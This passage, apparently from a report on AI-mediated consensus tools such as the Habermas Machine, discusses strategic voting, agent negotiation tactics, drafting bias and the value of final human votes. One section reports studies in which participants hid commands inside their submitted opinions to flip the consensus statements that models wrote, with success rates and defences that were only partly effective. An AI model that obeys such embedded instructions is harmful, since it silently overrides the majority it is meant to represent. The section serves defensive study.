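Rankings don't remove the problem entirely. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that if at least three options can win, any ranking rule that doesn't involve chance will sometimes reward a voter for lying, unless a single voter always decides the result. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) sets out a test of whether language models acting as voters can find lies that benefit them. Lying this way would be hard for a person using the Habermas Machine, who would have to write an opinion that leads a model to predict a false ranking that helps them, over drafts that don't exist yet. It would be easier on Habermolt, where agents can see the opinions and statements and update their rankings later.

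When a process selects a slate, people can sometimes gain by hiding their support for a statement. Suppose six residents share two places, so each statement needs three supporters. Four residents want a street closed to cars. One of those four and the other two residents want more buses. If the person who wants both claims not to care about the street, both statements still have three supporters and are chosen. If that person is honest, Process 1 may count them towards the street statement, which leaves the bus statement with only two supporters. Under the veto rule, participants who expect others to strike out the text they themselves like least can use their own turn to remove a popular compromise.

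Anthis and colleagues tested some related tactics in 5,947 discussions among agents that each represented a simulated person. The agents divided a budget among four priorities, and the researchers randomly varied each agent's instructions. The final budget was closer to what an agent's person wanted when the agent was told to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state the numbers it was asking for. Exaggerated numbers worked better than none but worse than honest ones. Agents also had more influence if they spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5 instead of one of the four other models.

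These results show what one agent can gain, but not what happens when everyone copies the tactic. A word limit and a single model for everyone would remove some of the advantages, but organisers can't easily stop people from telling their agents to be stubborn.

### Instructions hidden in opinions

Language models don't reliably distinguish text they should process from instructions they should follow. A participant can therefore submit an "opinion" that is really an instruction to the model that writes the statement. This is called prompt injection, and Boehmer and colleagues list it among the risks of their method.

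In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Jairo Gudiño-Rosero and co-authors tested such attacks on opinions from the Habermas Machine's UK trials. For each of 62 policy questions, they replaced one of the three to six opinions with an attack. Seven models, most of them small, then wrote consensus statements, and a classifier labelled each statement as for the proposal, against it or ambiguous. The researchers counted only cases where the statement written without an attack matched the majority's position.

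| Attacker's aim | Statement without the attack | Moved to the attacker's side |
|---|---|---|
| Support the proposal | Ambiguous | 79.2% |
| Support the proposal | Against | 58% |
| Oppose the proposal | Ambiguous | 49.2% |
| Oppose the proposal | For | 35.3% |

One participant could often decide the outcome, especially in evenly divided groups, which may need a mediator most. Each attack also removed a real opinion, so a few statements might have changed for that reason alone. Attacks phrased as commands worked better than emotional appeals or invented statistics. With nearly all the models, attacks in line with the manifestos of right-wing unionist parties succeeded more often than attacks in line with those of left-wing pro-independence parties.

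The researchers then added defences to one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B. Without defences, the attacks changed the statement's position in 57.9 percent of cases. A detector that deleted suspicious opinions reduced this to 47.7 percent. Converting each remaining opinion into a position and a short list of reasons reduced it to 41.6 percent, and training the model to count the positions before writing reduced it to 20.2 percent. The full set of defences also changed the position of about 15 percent of statements when there was no attack.

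The detector caught more than 99 percent of the attacks and deleted no genuine opinions, so the attack texts can't explain most of the 47.7 percent that still went wrong. The model must often have misjudged the majority among the remaining opinions, which would explain why training it to count helped so much. But this defence makes statements follow the majority, which is sometimes wrong for a statement of common ground. It might treat the extra weight that the Habermas Machine's revised statements gave to minorities as an error. The researchers also warn that attackers can study any published detector and write texts that evade it.

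An election among several drafts should offer some protection, but none of these tests included one. In the Habermas Machine, only the drafting model reads everyone's opinions. The reward model reads one person's text at a time, so an attack could distort the attacker's own predicted ranking but nobody else's. If one of the sixteen drafts escapes the attack, the other participants' predicted votes can still elect it. If each draft had an independent 60 percent chance of being corrupted, all sixteen would be corrupted only about 0.03 percent of the time. But the drafts all come from the same opinions, so an attack that works on one will probably work on many. The method that Fish and colleagues used for the abortion slate is safer in this respect, because it writes drafts for different groups of people and the attacker belongs to only some of them.

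### Bias in the drafting model

A drafting model can favor one side even when no one tries to manipulate it. The veto rule's guarantee depends directly on which texts the model tends to write, and the other methods can choose only from the drafts they get. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the original Habermas Machine prevented exact duplicates but had no other mechanism to make its drafts varied or representative.

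This bias can appear in summaries of many opinions. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* used a program to find people whose reasons were unusual, even if their overall position was common. On the two questions it studied in detail, the summaries scored 0.03 to 0.04 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, at representing these people. For randomly chosen groups of the same size, the difference was at most 0.002. Few of the people with unusual reasons thought they held a minority opinion, so many might not expect a summary to leave them out.

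Small biases could matter more in a large process. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which people exchange opinions through a biased AI system and the bias grows as they influence one another. Something similar could happen if one model wrote the statements for all 100 virtual tables. Any bias in the model would push the statements in the same direction at every table and carry over to the next level, whereas mistakes by 100 different human mediators would partly cancel out.

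### What a final vote would catch

If participants read the final statements and vote on them in person, they can stop some of these problems:

| Problem | Would a final human vote catch it? |
|---|---|
| A hidden instruction reverses the majority's position | Probably, if an unaffected statement is also on the ballot |
| A hidden instruction tips an evenly divided group | Often not, because half of the voters may like the result |
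| The model never drafts a good compromise | No, because nobody can vote for it |
| An AI representative misstates its user's opinion | Only if the mistake shows in the final statements |
| A majority exaggerates or votes strategically against a minority | Not if the majority decides the final vote too |
| Someone registers fake participants | No, if the fake participants can also vote |

The ballot should therefore include some texts that the model didn't write, as in the verification vote that Fish and colleagues propose. Even then, a slightly biased statement could win because people find it acceptable, much as participants liked live facilitators who shifted money between charities. A vote among agents would not provide the same check, since an agent that is wrong about its user's views would probably repeat the mistake when it votes.

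A final vote can stay manageable however large the group is. Reading four statements takes a few minutes, and a random sample of 1,000 people is enough to estimate support for each. If the organisers draw the sample from an electoral roll instead of the platform's users, fake accounts have no vote. But a group that makes up 2 percent of the population would have only about 20 people in the sample, too few to tell reliably whether the group finds a statement acceptable.
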